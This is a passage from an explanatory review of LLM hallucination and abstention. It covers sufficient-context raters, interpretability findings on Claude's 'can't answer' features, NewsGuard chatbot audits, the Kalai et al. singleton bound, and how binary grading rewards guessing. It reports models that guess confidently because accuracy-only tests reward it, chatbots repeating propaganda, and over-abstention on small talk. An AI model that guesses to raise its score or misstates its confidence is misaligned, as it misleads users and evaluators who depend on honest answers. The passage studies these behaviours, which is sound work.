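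Suppose 55 of 100 questions have insufficient context, and a model answers 40% of those 55 correctly. Abstaining on all 55 would prevent at most 33 false answers and discard 22 correct ones. Abstaining would discard far fewer correct answers about private documents, such as a landlord's leases, because the model can't answer from memory. On the human-labelled questions, which Joren and colleagues chose to depend on the context, models answered only 8–23% correctly when the context was insufficient.

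Their remedy combines the rater's label with the model's own confidence:

1. A cheaper rater, FLAMe, splits the context into pieces of 1,600 tokens and labels it sufficient if any piece is. This could miss an answer whose facts lie in different pieces.
2. The model rates its confidence. Closed models give their two likeliest answers with a probability for each. Open models produce 20 answers and then judge repeatedly whether they are correct.
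3. A simple statistical model, logistic regression, turns the label and the confidence into one score that predicts whether the answer is a hallucination.
4. The system abstains if the score crosses a threshold, which the operator can set to suit the use.

Among the questions the system answered, using the rater along with the model's confidence raised the share of correct answers by 2–10% over using confidence alone. The gain exceeded 5% for Gemini on HotpotQA when the system answered about 70% of the questions. There was no gain for Gemma on Musique, where the model was right so rarely (18.4% of the time) that its confidence already predicted most of the errors. Reducing false answers still requires more abstentions, but the rater somewhat improves this tradeoff.

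Training the model itself to abstain worked badly in the same study. Joren and colleagues changed the answers in 400 of 2,000 examples to "I don't know" and trained Mistral 7B on the full set. On Musique, the trained model abstained on only 1–2% of questions, down from 11.8% before training, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to about 75%. This may be partly because they kept the version of the trained model with the most correct answers, which favours a model that answers more.

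Models with more specialised training have not clearly done better. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested three models that their developers had fine-tuned to abstain. One of them, Abstain-R1, had a correct-abstention rate of 87.7% while attempting 73.1% of questions. The general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash matched that rate while attempting 78.7%. The other two fine-tuned models had higher rates, but only by attempting fewer questions than any other system, and the differences were smaller than the margin of error. The three models' training did not quite match the task tested, and Abstain-R1's did not include retrieved text.

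### Whether any text raises confidence

Joren and colleagues suggest that models abstain less often when given documents because any added context raises the models' confidence. This was a guess, since the researchers did not compare confidence with and without documents. Research on the internal workings of one model offers a possible mechanism.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied one of the company's own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They looked for features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how they strengthen or suppress one another. A group of "can't answer" features becomes active whenever someone asks the model a question in its chat format, so the model declines to answer by default. If it recognises a name in the question, "known entity" features suppress the "can't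 answer" features. Claude therefore answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to name a sport for Michael Batkin, whose name it doesn't recognise.

To test this account, the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features while Claude processed the question about Batkin. Claude then named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess.

The same mechanism can fail without interference when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact. Claude named a famous paper when asked for one by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, but he did not write it. It declined to answer when asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors. Some of the "known entity" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer about him too.

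Retrieved passages might have a similar effect. A search for Michael Batkin would return text that repeats his name, which could make the name look familiar even if no passage mentions a sport. Lindsey and colleagues did not test this, because their prompts on hallucination were short questions with no documents attached. Their method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, although these determine how information moves from a document to the answer. Even for short prompts, the method gave a satisfying explanation only about a quarter of the time, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimates that a person needs several hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words. Researchers could test the effect directly by giving Claude passages about Batkin that never mention a sport and measuring whether the "can't answer" features weaken.

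Other experiments show that a model's willingness to answer can change while its knowledge stays the same. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* reports that pushing open models along their internal direction for abstention raised abstentions from 0–44% to 88–98% on questions that were ambiguous, subjective or about fast-changing facts. But abstentions also rose to 64–90% on small talk, which gives a model no reason to abstain. Llama, for example, responded to "Hey man, what's up?" by pointing out that there was no earlier conversation.

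Text in the context can also change how often a model abstains, even when it adds no evidence. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* found that, when the evidence was neutral, inserting a confident earlier answer that appeared to come from the assistant lowered abstentions by 32 percentage points for Gemma and 7 points for gpt-oss.

When the supplied text lacks the answer, whether a model abstains probably depends more on how closely the text resembles an answer than on whether there is any text at all. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), researchers took legal questions and removed the supporting passage and others on its topic. When they substituted random passages, the correct refusal rate was 95%. When they substituted passages that a search system had picked for their resemblance to the question, the rate varied sharply with the search method.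 Irrelevant text can still do harm, since Rodionov and colleagues found that passages of Shakespeare raised a model's confidence in its reasoning.

### Chatbots that gained web search

Commercial chatbots seem to offer a large natural experiment, because many gained web search between 2024 and 2025. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests leading chatbots on false claims in the news. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) attributes the increase to web search, saying that the chatbots stopped declining to answer and began drawing on unreliable websites. NewsGuard sells data for improving AI models, so it has a commercial interest in these results.

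The table adds figures for June and July 2025. The June figures come from a monthly report by NewsGuard (2025), and the July figures come from its *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). Both reports covered 11 chatbots, while the August 2025 audit covered 10.

| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Did not answer | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
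| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Over the year, non-responses fell by 31 percentage points, while false claims rose by 17 and debunks by 14. Among the prompts the chatbots answered, the share of false claims rose from 26% to 35%, well short of doubling.

The fall in non-responses continues through all four audits, so it looks reliable. The rate of false claims jumped 15 points between July and August 2025 alone, almost as much as over the whole year, which makes its rise look unreliable. Each audit uses false claims spreading that month, as NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains, so one month's claims may be harder to debunk than another's. Some prompts also imitate a person trying to produce propaganda, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use.

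Besides adding search, developers had updated the chatbots to decline fewer prompts, as Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points out. NewsGuard's explanation doesn't fit Perplexity well, because Perplexity had searched the web since its launch in 2022. According to The Decoder, it debunked every false claim in August 2024 but repeated almost half of them a year later. Gaining search can't explain that decline, though worse search results might.

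Many of these errors also differ from those that Joren and colleagues studied. Euronews (2025) reported that six chatbots repeated as fact a false claim that Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. Several of the chatbots linked to a Russian propaganda network. Because the network's pages contained an answer, though a false one, the context was sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition, and their rater would not have flagged it.

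Telling a model to abstain when the text lacks the answer doesn't reliably work. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one, and instructions to abstain failed to protect the small models it tested. The paper counts only abstention as correct, which is a demanding standard because a model that reads one altered passage can notice the change only if it remembers the right answer or finds another clue.

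### Chatbots tested in 2026

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested the same chatbots on the same news with search on and off, which avoids the main weakness of comparing one year with another. The test was part of *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, a study of six chatbots, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro. In February 2026 they wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from same-day BBC stories in six languages. With search on, accuracy over the full set ranged from 69% for GPT-4o mini to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. In the separate test with search on and off, accuracy was 89–97% with search and 51–61% without it.

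Search therefore greatly reduced errors on these questions. The result doesn't show how search affected abstention, because the questions had five options and the scoring rewarded guessing. The multiple-choice format also inflated the chatbots' accuracy, which was 16–17 points lower in a one-day check where they had to write the answers themselves.

Most of the remaining errors arose because the search had not found the right text. In 39% of them, it returned nothing relevant enough, and in another 33% the chatbot answered from a source on the same topic that gave different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but one chatbot answered 10% from an English-language page. Suzgun and colleagues don't regard such replies as hallucinations in the usual sense, because they match the page the chatbot found, but the person asking still gets a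 confident false answer. The percentages are approximate, because three language models sorted the errors and all three agreed on only 55% of them.

The chatbots did much worse when the question contained a false detail, such as a quotation attributed to the wrong person. The four leading models' accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70%, and the most vulnerable model accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Noticing the error did not guarantee a correct answer. According to the summary in Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but answered only 55% of the questions correctly, while Grok 4 flagged 59% and answered 70% correctly.

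A more recent test suggests that chatbots filter out some of the falsehoods that search returns. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. The stories went unchallenged less often in the chatbots' answers than on the first page of ordinary search results, and most often in the AI summaries that search engines place above those results.

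NPR's results are not clear evidence of improvement since August 2025. NPR used no prompts that imitated propagandists, and some of the stories were months old, which gave fact-checkers time to publish corrections for the chatbots to find. In NewsGuard's January 2026 audit, the *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), 11 chatbots still repeated false claims more than 28% of the time.

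## Why next-word training produces false facts

When a search finds nothing useful, a chatbot can still answer from what it learned in training, and that answer may be false. Errors in the training text may explain some false answers, but Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining would lead a model to produce some false statements even if every sentence it learned from were true. They published the proof in *Nature* in April 2026, after a preprint in September 2025. They also argue that tests which reward guessing help the errors survive later training, but the proof does not depend on that argument.

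The proof gives a lower bound on the rate of false statements a model makes when certain conditions hold. The mathematics is sound and fairly short, but it is much less clear how many real facts and chatbots meet those conditions.

### Using a language model as a classifier

The proof starts from a finite set of plausible statements, each either valid or an error. "I don't know" counts as valid. The training text contains only valid statements, though not all of them. A language model assigns every statement a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens.

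Kalai and colleagues then define a second task, which is to label statements as valid or not. Half of the test statements come from the same source as the training text, with the same frequencies, and the other half are random errors. Any language model can do this task without further training. It labels a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. The bound connects the two tasks:

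error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

- The error rate is the probability that the model produces an error when it generates a statement.
- The misclassification rate is the share of test statements that the model labels wrongly when it acts as a classifier.
- |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is tiny for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.
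- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in true text.

To see where the 2 comes from, suppose the classifier accepts an error. The model must have assigned that error a probability above 1/|*E*|, but the error appears in the classification test with probability only 1/(2|*E*|). It therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the misclassification rate.

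Suppose the classifier rejects valid statements that make up 30% of true text. This adds 15 percentage points to its misclassification rate, because only half of the test statements are valid. If the model is calibrated, about 30% of its output also falls at or below the threshold. At most |*V*| valid statements fall in that range, each with a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so they make up at most |*V*|/|*E*| of all output, and the rest of the 30% must be errors.

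The bound can be very close to the model's real error rate. For example, a model that has never seen the birthdays of 1,000 people might spread its probability evenly over all 365,000 combinations of person and date. Every combination then falls just below the threshold of 1/364,000, so the classifier rejects everything and mislabels half of the test. Miscalibration is zero because no combination lies above the threshold. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.73%, and the model's real error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73%.

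When errors greatly outnumber valid statements, a calibrated model that rarely generated errors would also be good at classifying statements as valid or not. So if no classifier can do this well, no calibrated model can avoid errors. A good classifier may still be a poor generator, so in this sense generating valid text is harder than recognising it.

The same reasoning applies to errors not caused by missing facts. A trigram model, the standard kind in the 1980s, predicts each word from the previous two. It cannot distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from the same sentence beginning with "He", so it must complete both the same way. If the only choices are "her mind" and "his mind", it will be wrong at least half the time. Modern models have weaknesses of this type too. In ten trials reported in OpenAI's preprint, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 every time when asked how many Ds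 are in "DEEPSEEK". The model reads the word in chunks of several letters, which makes it hard to count individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out as it reasons, correctly answers 1.

### Why pretraining keeps δ small

The pretraining objective pushes δ towards zero, which matters because the bound would mean little if δ were usually large. Developers train a model to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln(probability) over text that people wrote. The loss is high when the model gives that text low probabilities.

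Suppose that statements above the threshold make up 80% of true text but only 70% of the model's output. Multiplying all their probabilities by 1.1, then rescaling so that everything still adds up to 1, changes the loss by

ln(1 + 0.1 × 0.7) − 0.8 × ln(1.1) ≈ −0.009.

The loss falls, so the model had not reached a minimum. Horokh and Rizzo derive the general result that, for very small adjustments, the loss changes at a rate of exactly δ. Any model flexible enough to make this adjustment can therefore still improve until δ reaches zero.

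This argument uses the loss over all true text, whereas developers train on a finite sample. A model that memorised its sample could have a very low training loss and still be badly calibrated on other text. There is some direct evidence that pretrained models are calibrated, at least on multiple-choice tests. The preprint reprints results showing that, before reinforcement learning, GPT-4's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, and that they matched less well afterwards. A multiple-choice test has only a few possible answers, so this is indirect evidence about calibration over whole statements.

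Calibration in the theorem also differs from honesty about confidence. A model that replies "I don't know" about every unfamiliar birthday describes its own uncertainty accurately. But if people writing about birthdays usually give a date, the model's output differs from what they write, and δ is large.

### Facts that appear only once

To get a number from the bound, Kalai and colleagues consider facts that follow no pattern. Each question has one correct answer, which is random and independent of all the others, so learning a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help a model predict another person's. A singleton is a question that is answered exactly once in the training data. The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples.

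Suppose ten training examples give a birthday. Five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and two give the birthdays of private individuals, one each. The singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%. An example removed at random has a 20% chance of giving a fact that appears nowhere in the other nine. The singleton rate therefore measures how often an example is new relative to the rest of the data, so it is a good estimate of how often the next example will be new. Alan Turing devised this estimator, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

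The estimator matters because a model can do no better than chance on facts it has never seen. In the proof, the true answers to unseen questions might as well be picked after training has finished, since nothing in the training data depends on them. Any classifier will then mislabel about half of the test statements on those questions, and doubling that half gives roughly the singleton rate. With *s* for the singleton rate, *N* for the number of training examples and |*E*<sub>c</sub>| for the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, the result is

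error rate ≥ *s* − 2/|*E*<sub>c</sub>| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

This holds with a probability of at least 99%. The 2 is there because each question has two valid replies, the right answer and "I don't know". The third term, which Kalai and colleagues derive in their supplement, allows for an unrepresentative sample. These are the results for birthdays, with a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates and δ at zero:

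| Training examples | 2/364 | (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* | Lower bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.5% | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.5% | 1.5% | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.5% | 0.2% | 19.3% |

The bound rises with more training data only because the allowance for sampling error shrinks. The singleton rate is 20% in every row, so the extra data doesn't cause more errors here. With fewer than about 330,000 examples, the bound is below zero and gives no information. Kalai and colleagues also prove an upper limit for a simple calibrated method that memorises the answers it has seen and guesses the others. Its error rate is at most 21.2% with a million examples and 20.0% with ten billion. The singleton rate is therefore close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve, and the 7.7% figure is lower mostly because the bound is loose.

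The main text of the paper gives the rule of thumb that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This singleton rate is a share of mentions, so in the example with Einstein and Curie, half of the people have birthdays that appear only once, but the rate is 20%. The error rate likewise gives more weight to people whom the training text discusses more often, so users who mostly ask about obscure people would see more errors than the bound suggests, and users who ask about celebrities would see fewer. The 20% is an illustration, as the paper does not measure a singleton rate in real pretraining data.

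### What the new theorem adds

The singleton bound extends a result from Kalai and Vempala (2023). In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, they showed that a calibrated model's hallucination rate is at least about the share of facts that appear only once in the training data (monofacts), minus the model's miscalibration. Their example was a post about somebody eating a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. If half of such posts appear only once, about half of the similar posts that a calibrated model generates should be false.

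The earlier model generated statements without being asked a question, and its training text never included "I don't know". The 2026 theorem allows for both questions and abstentions, so it can address an obvious remedy, which is to add honest abstentions to the training text. Suppose that when people are asked for a certain private individual's birthday, 70% of the replies in the text come from people who know the date and give it, and the other 30% are "I don't know". A calibrated model that was not trained on the date will match these rates, abstaining 30% of the time and inventing a date the other 70%.

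The newer theorem also requires less calibration. It compares the model's output with true text at a single probability threshold, rather than across many ranges of probability as the earlier theorem does. Because it relies on classification, it covers errors like the miscounted letters, which the earlier result left out.

Neither theorem explains invented references to books and articles, one of the best-known types of hallucination. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so most references should appear several times in the training data, and the singleton rate should be low. A plausible explanation is that models don't store titles well. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store so many, and Kalai and colleagues similarly blame the way a neural network stores them, which is less reliable than a database.

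### Experiments that control how often facts repeat

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship most directly in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, because these are simple enough to train thousands of times. Each training set had 10,000 film facts from the database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They could set the monofact rate anywhere from 0% to 100% by changing how unevenly the facts repeated. Each trained model then generated 10,000 new statements.

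The share of false statements rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared only once, from about 0% when none did to about 50% when all did. That is half the rise the bound implies for perfectly calibrated models. But the models became less calibrated as the monofact rate rose, and the bound subtracts miscalibration. Miao and Kearns use the bound as a guide rather than strictly testing it, because they found that the exact relationship varied considerably with the model and the data. Their results are therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

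They also changed calibration while holding the monofact rate fixed. Counting about 6% of the training statements twice made the bigram models overconfident about them. This raised miscalibration and in some cases halved hallucination. When they counted every statement twice, miscalibration and hallucination returned to their original levels because the relative frequencies were unchanged.

Next, they fine-tuned four small, older language models on 10,000 invented biographies. Less repetition again led to more hallucination. In the last stage of training T5-small, with a monofact rate of about 28%, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times. Hallucination fell by about 40%, while the model's ability to complete a prompted fact stayed about the same. Continuing with ordinary training instead slowly improved that ability but left hallucination higher.

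In the two GPT-2 models, however, repeating biographies late in training increased hallucination, while repeating them early reduced it by 8–10%. GPT-2's design is closer to that of today's chatbots than T5's is, so this result limits how far the method can be trusted. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because under a lower bound, miscalibration makes fewer errors possible but doesn't guarantee fewer.

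Kalai and colleagues cite this study as largely confirming the relationship. However, its review was not very independent of the theorem. The published version lists the reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of the Georgia Institute of Technology, whose initials and affiliations match those of Kalai and Vempala, who proved the theorem.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Some models never hallucinate, and the bound allows for them. Horokh and Rizzo consider a model that answers "I don't know" to everything. As a classifier, it rejects nearly every valid statement, which would normally imply a high error rate, but its δ is close to 1 and cancels the rest of the bound. A model that only recites its training text also makes no errors. Its δ is the share of true text missing from the training data, which is roughly the singleton rate, so δ again cancels the rest of the bound.

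Neither model would be very useful. OpenAI's preprint describes a slightly more practical one, a program that answers whatever it can from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". The preprint concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained. Kalai and Vempala likewise warn against reading their title as a claim that hallucination is inevitable.

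The most important limit on the theorem as an explanation of chatbots is that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can teach a model to abstain where its training text would have given an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have learned something like this, since Lindsey and colleagues found that it declines by default when it doesn't recognise a name. Kalai and colleagues accept that a well-aligned model "should be poorly calibrated" in their sense. The theorem therefore explains why pretraining creates a tendency to invent facts, but it sets no minimum rate of false facts for the finished chatbot. Explaining why the tendency survives requires a separate argument about later training.

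Other theoretical work, summarised in the preprint, suggests that hallucination is harder to avoid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) studied a conflict between consistency (avoiding invalid output) and breadth (being able to produce the full variety of valid output). For many types of language, any model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones. This result does not depend on calibration, so making a model less calibrated does not remove the conflict.

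The database program is consistent with this result, because it avoids errors by giving up breadth. The two accounts differ mainly in how they describe the situation. Under both, a developer can prevent false statements by accepting that the model will say less, but neither result shows how much less in practice. OpenAI's summary for general readers still calls hallucinations "a fundamental challenge for all large language models".

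### Unseen facts that are not random

Both singleton bounds treat facts as arbitrary, but many facts follow patterns. Knowing a person's name and country improves a guess about their native language, and chemistry rules out most combinations of elements. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) criticise Kalai and Vempala's theorem, the earlier of the two, for assuming that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Because false statements vastly outnumber true ones, a model under that assumption would have almost no chance of stating a new truth, and scientific discovery would be practically impossible.

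Uzunoglu and colleagues instead assume that the training data make some unseen statements fairly plausible without showing whether they are true. If each of these statements has a probability *q* of being true, a model that asserts them will produce, on average, *q*/(1 − *q*) discoveries for every hallucination. The model makes one discovery per hallucination if *q* is 50%, and one for every nine hallucinations if *q* is 10%. A high singleton rate is then partly a good sign, because it indicates that more remains to be discovered.

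The researchers tested this by fine-tuning two open models to propose a material's chemical formula from its elements, properties and structure. The test materials had entered a public database after the models' training data ended. Both models identified more of these materials as the share of monofacts in the fine-tuning data rose from 0% to 100%. When gpt-oss-20b was also tested on unseen materials from the same period as the fine-tuning data, discoveries and hallucinations rose together. When the researchers trained that model on the same data three or five times, a higher monofact rate worsened its calibration and no longer increased discoveries.

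In the materials experiment, a "monofact" is a set of elements that appears once, such as iron and oxygen, but several materials can share a set. The experiment therefore varied a looser measure than the theorem's singleton rate. It also counted an output as a discovery only if it exactly matched the recorded formula, so some outputs counted as hallucinations could be real materials.

Kalai and Vempala address this criticism by limiting their result to facts without a pattern, and they acknowledge that it may fail where facts are partly predictable. The assumption of no pattern is nearly right for birthdays. But a guess at someone's profession or home town will be right more often than chance, so the singleton rate will overstate the errors. Even then, a model that guesses will sometimes be wrong unless a pattern determines the answer.

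### When the fact is in the context

The singleton bound concerns facts that the training data do not settle, but a document in the context can settle them. A model that has never seen a private individual's birthday has to guess or abstain, unless the context includes a source that gives the date, such as an obituary. Kalai and Vempala similarly suggest letting a model consult a database of facts, which could help even if the database contained nothing beyond the training data.

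They also find no clear statistical reason why a model must make errors about a document it has been given. If a system can check answers against the document, it can filter out the ones that fail. So the theorem gives no reason to expect more hallucination as the amount of source material grows. In its formula, *N* counts training examples, and no term counts the documents or tokens in the context.

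The more general bound, based on classification, does apply to questions that come with documents, because the documents can be part of the prompt. The misclassification rate then describes how well the model separates answers that the documents support from answers that they don't. If sixty similar leases make that harder than ten, the rate will rise, and so will the bound. But the theorem takes the rate as given, so it can't predict whether that happens. A model can fail even when the prompt is one short sentence that contains everything it needs, as the miscounted Ds in "DEEPSEEK" show.

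If the documents don't contain the answer either, the model is again guessing, as it would for a birthday it never saw in training. RIKER's questions about leases that don't exist put the model in this position. The theorem doesn't predict how often a chatbot will invent answers to them, because it assumes that questions follow the same distribution as the pretraining text, which these do not, and that the model has kept the calibration it had after pretraining. A property that all pretrained models share also can't explain why fabrication rates in Roig's March study ranged from 1% to 78% on the same 32,000 tokens of documents.

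## Tests that count only correct answers

Even if pretraining gives every model a tendency to invent facts, developers could train much of it away later. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests give them too little reason to. Most popular tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores an otherwise identical model that abstains, and developers choose between models partly by those scores. The argument about scoring can be proved in a line of algebra. The evidence that scoring has shaped how models behave is indirect, and test results from late 2026 only partly fit the argument.

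### When a guess pays

Under binary grading, a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0. A guess never scores less than an abstention, and on average it scores more if the model has any chance of being right. OpenAI gives the example of a birthday the model doesn't know, where a guess has a 1-in-365 chance of being correct. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that always guessed would on average gain 10 points and give 3,640 false answers.

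A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If an error costs *L* points, answering earns

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). Kalai and colleagues call this break-even confidence *t*. The last column of the table gives the average score for answering with 60% confidence.

| Penalty *L* | Break-even confidence *t* | Average score at 60% confidence |
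|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 |
| 1/3 | 25% | 0.47 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 |

With a penalty of 1/3 point for each wrong answer, a blind guess among four options scores zero on average. Testers can create the same incentive without a penalty by awarding *t* points for an abstention. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns 0, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 points sets the same threshold.

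No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question. As Kalai and colleagues point out, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. If the penalty is too low, the test favours overconfident models, and if it is too high, the test favours models that abstain too readily.

### Ten popular tests

Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from four leaderboards, mostly as they stood in June 2025, to find out how common binary grading is. Nine gave essentially no credit for abstaining. The nine included GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice tests of academic knowledge; SWE-bench, which uses real programming problems; and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions.

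The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to score replies to real users out of 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an answer containing invented facts.

Humanity's Last Exam also requires models to state their confidence in each answer, and reports how far their confidence differs from their accuracy. This difference doesn't measure hallucination, because a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

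The survey is good evidence about the best-known tests of mid-2025, but ten tests chosen for their prominence can't represent the whole field. One of the leaderboards is part of HELM, a much larger collection that also has questions where "I don't know" is the right answer. In one of these questions, the model must say who probably planted a bomb, given only that a Christian and a Muslim ran from the scene. Some of the ten tests also have little to do with facts. In SWE-bench, for example, a wrong answer is usually faulty code. Binary grading on such tests might still encourage a general habit of attempting every question, but the survey could not test this.

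### Similar accuracy, very different error rates

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. Results on it show how much an accuracy score can leave out. Kalai and colleagues tested two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, first with the questions alone and then with an added instruction that only correct answers would earn credit.

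| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5 mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, scoring stated | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, scoring stated | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5 mini but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. A penalty of a tenth of a point per error would put GPT-5 mini ahead. OpenAI had published similar figures in 2025, with 24% accuracy and a 75% error rate for o4-mini, and 22% accuracy and a 26% error rate for GPT-5 mini.

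Once a short instruction in the prompt stated the scoring, GPT-5 mini answered almost every question. Its share of correct answers rose by about 6 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 56. Only about one in ten of the extra answers was right, so the model had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have gotten wrong.

The comparison doesn't show that binary grading made o4-mini guess, because o4-mini and GPT-5 mini differ in many other ways. If anything, it counts against a strict version of the argument, since OpenAI released GPT-5 mini even though it scored slightly lower than o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy.

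### Stating the penalty in the question

The proposed remedy is the open rubric, a test question that includes the scoring rules for wrong answers and abstentions. Kalai and colleagues want developers of existing tests to adopt it, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence when so many others reward guessing.

A February 2026 experiment on SimpleQA tested whether a given scoring rule would favour adopting a simple method of reducing hallucination in Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers each question twice, then judges whether the two answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and abstains if they don't. The table shows the results without any stated scoring rule. The percentage of wrong answers is each model's accuracy minus its score with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer.

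| Model | Correct, without → with the check | Wrong, without → with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude. It also lowered the accuracy of all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

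When the question stated the scoring, the check raised all four models' scores at every penalty tested, including zero. At zero, however, the researchers changed the method. The check normally works by abstaining, but the models were told never to abstain at that penalty, so they picked the better of their two answers instead. This raised accuracy by 1 or 2 points. It shows that models told the scoring can avoid losing accuracy, but the gain came from a second attempt at the question, not from admitting uncertainty.

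With a penalty of 1, the check helped even when the question didn't mention the scoring. GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the penalty without using the check also raised the models' scores, by between 0.03 and 0.20, because it let them adjust how often they answered. Grok 4 gained the most, rising from 0.02 to 0.22, slightly more than it gained from the check alone.

The models still answered far too often at higher penalties. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative score with a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right, even though the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. An open rubric, which states the penalty, can reveal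 this overconfidence but doesn't eliminate it.

### From scores to behaviour

The weakest premise is that developers rely on these scores enough when selecting models to keep the models guessing. Kalai and colleagues point out that Google's published results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's for its own models include many of the tests in their survey. They also note that Google used accuracy as the headline SimpleQA result when it announced Gemini 3, which the test's creators had not intended. This shows that the companies advertise accuracy. The paper does not document how much accuracy influences internal decisions about training data or which model to release, although three of its four authors worked at OpenAI.

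The experiment shows which version of a model each scoring rule would favour, but it can't supply the missing evidence of a causal effect, because it tested finished models and trained none of them on the scores. OpenAI concedes in its own summary that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Showing a causal effect requires training runs that change only the reward.

Developers have reasons to reduce hallucination even when tests count only correct answers. Users complain about false answers, and companies now advertise low hallucination rates. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra listed a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI changed to 2% within about three hours. The same revision lowered the figure for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%, and OpenAI changed the metric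 again later. The revisions are a reason for caution about the numbers, but the decision to publish them suggests that OpenAI doesn't think only accuracy matters.

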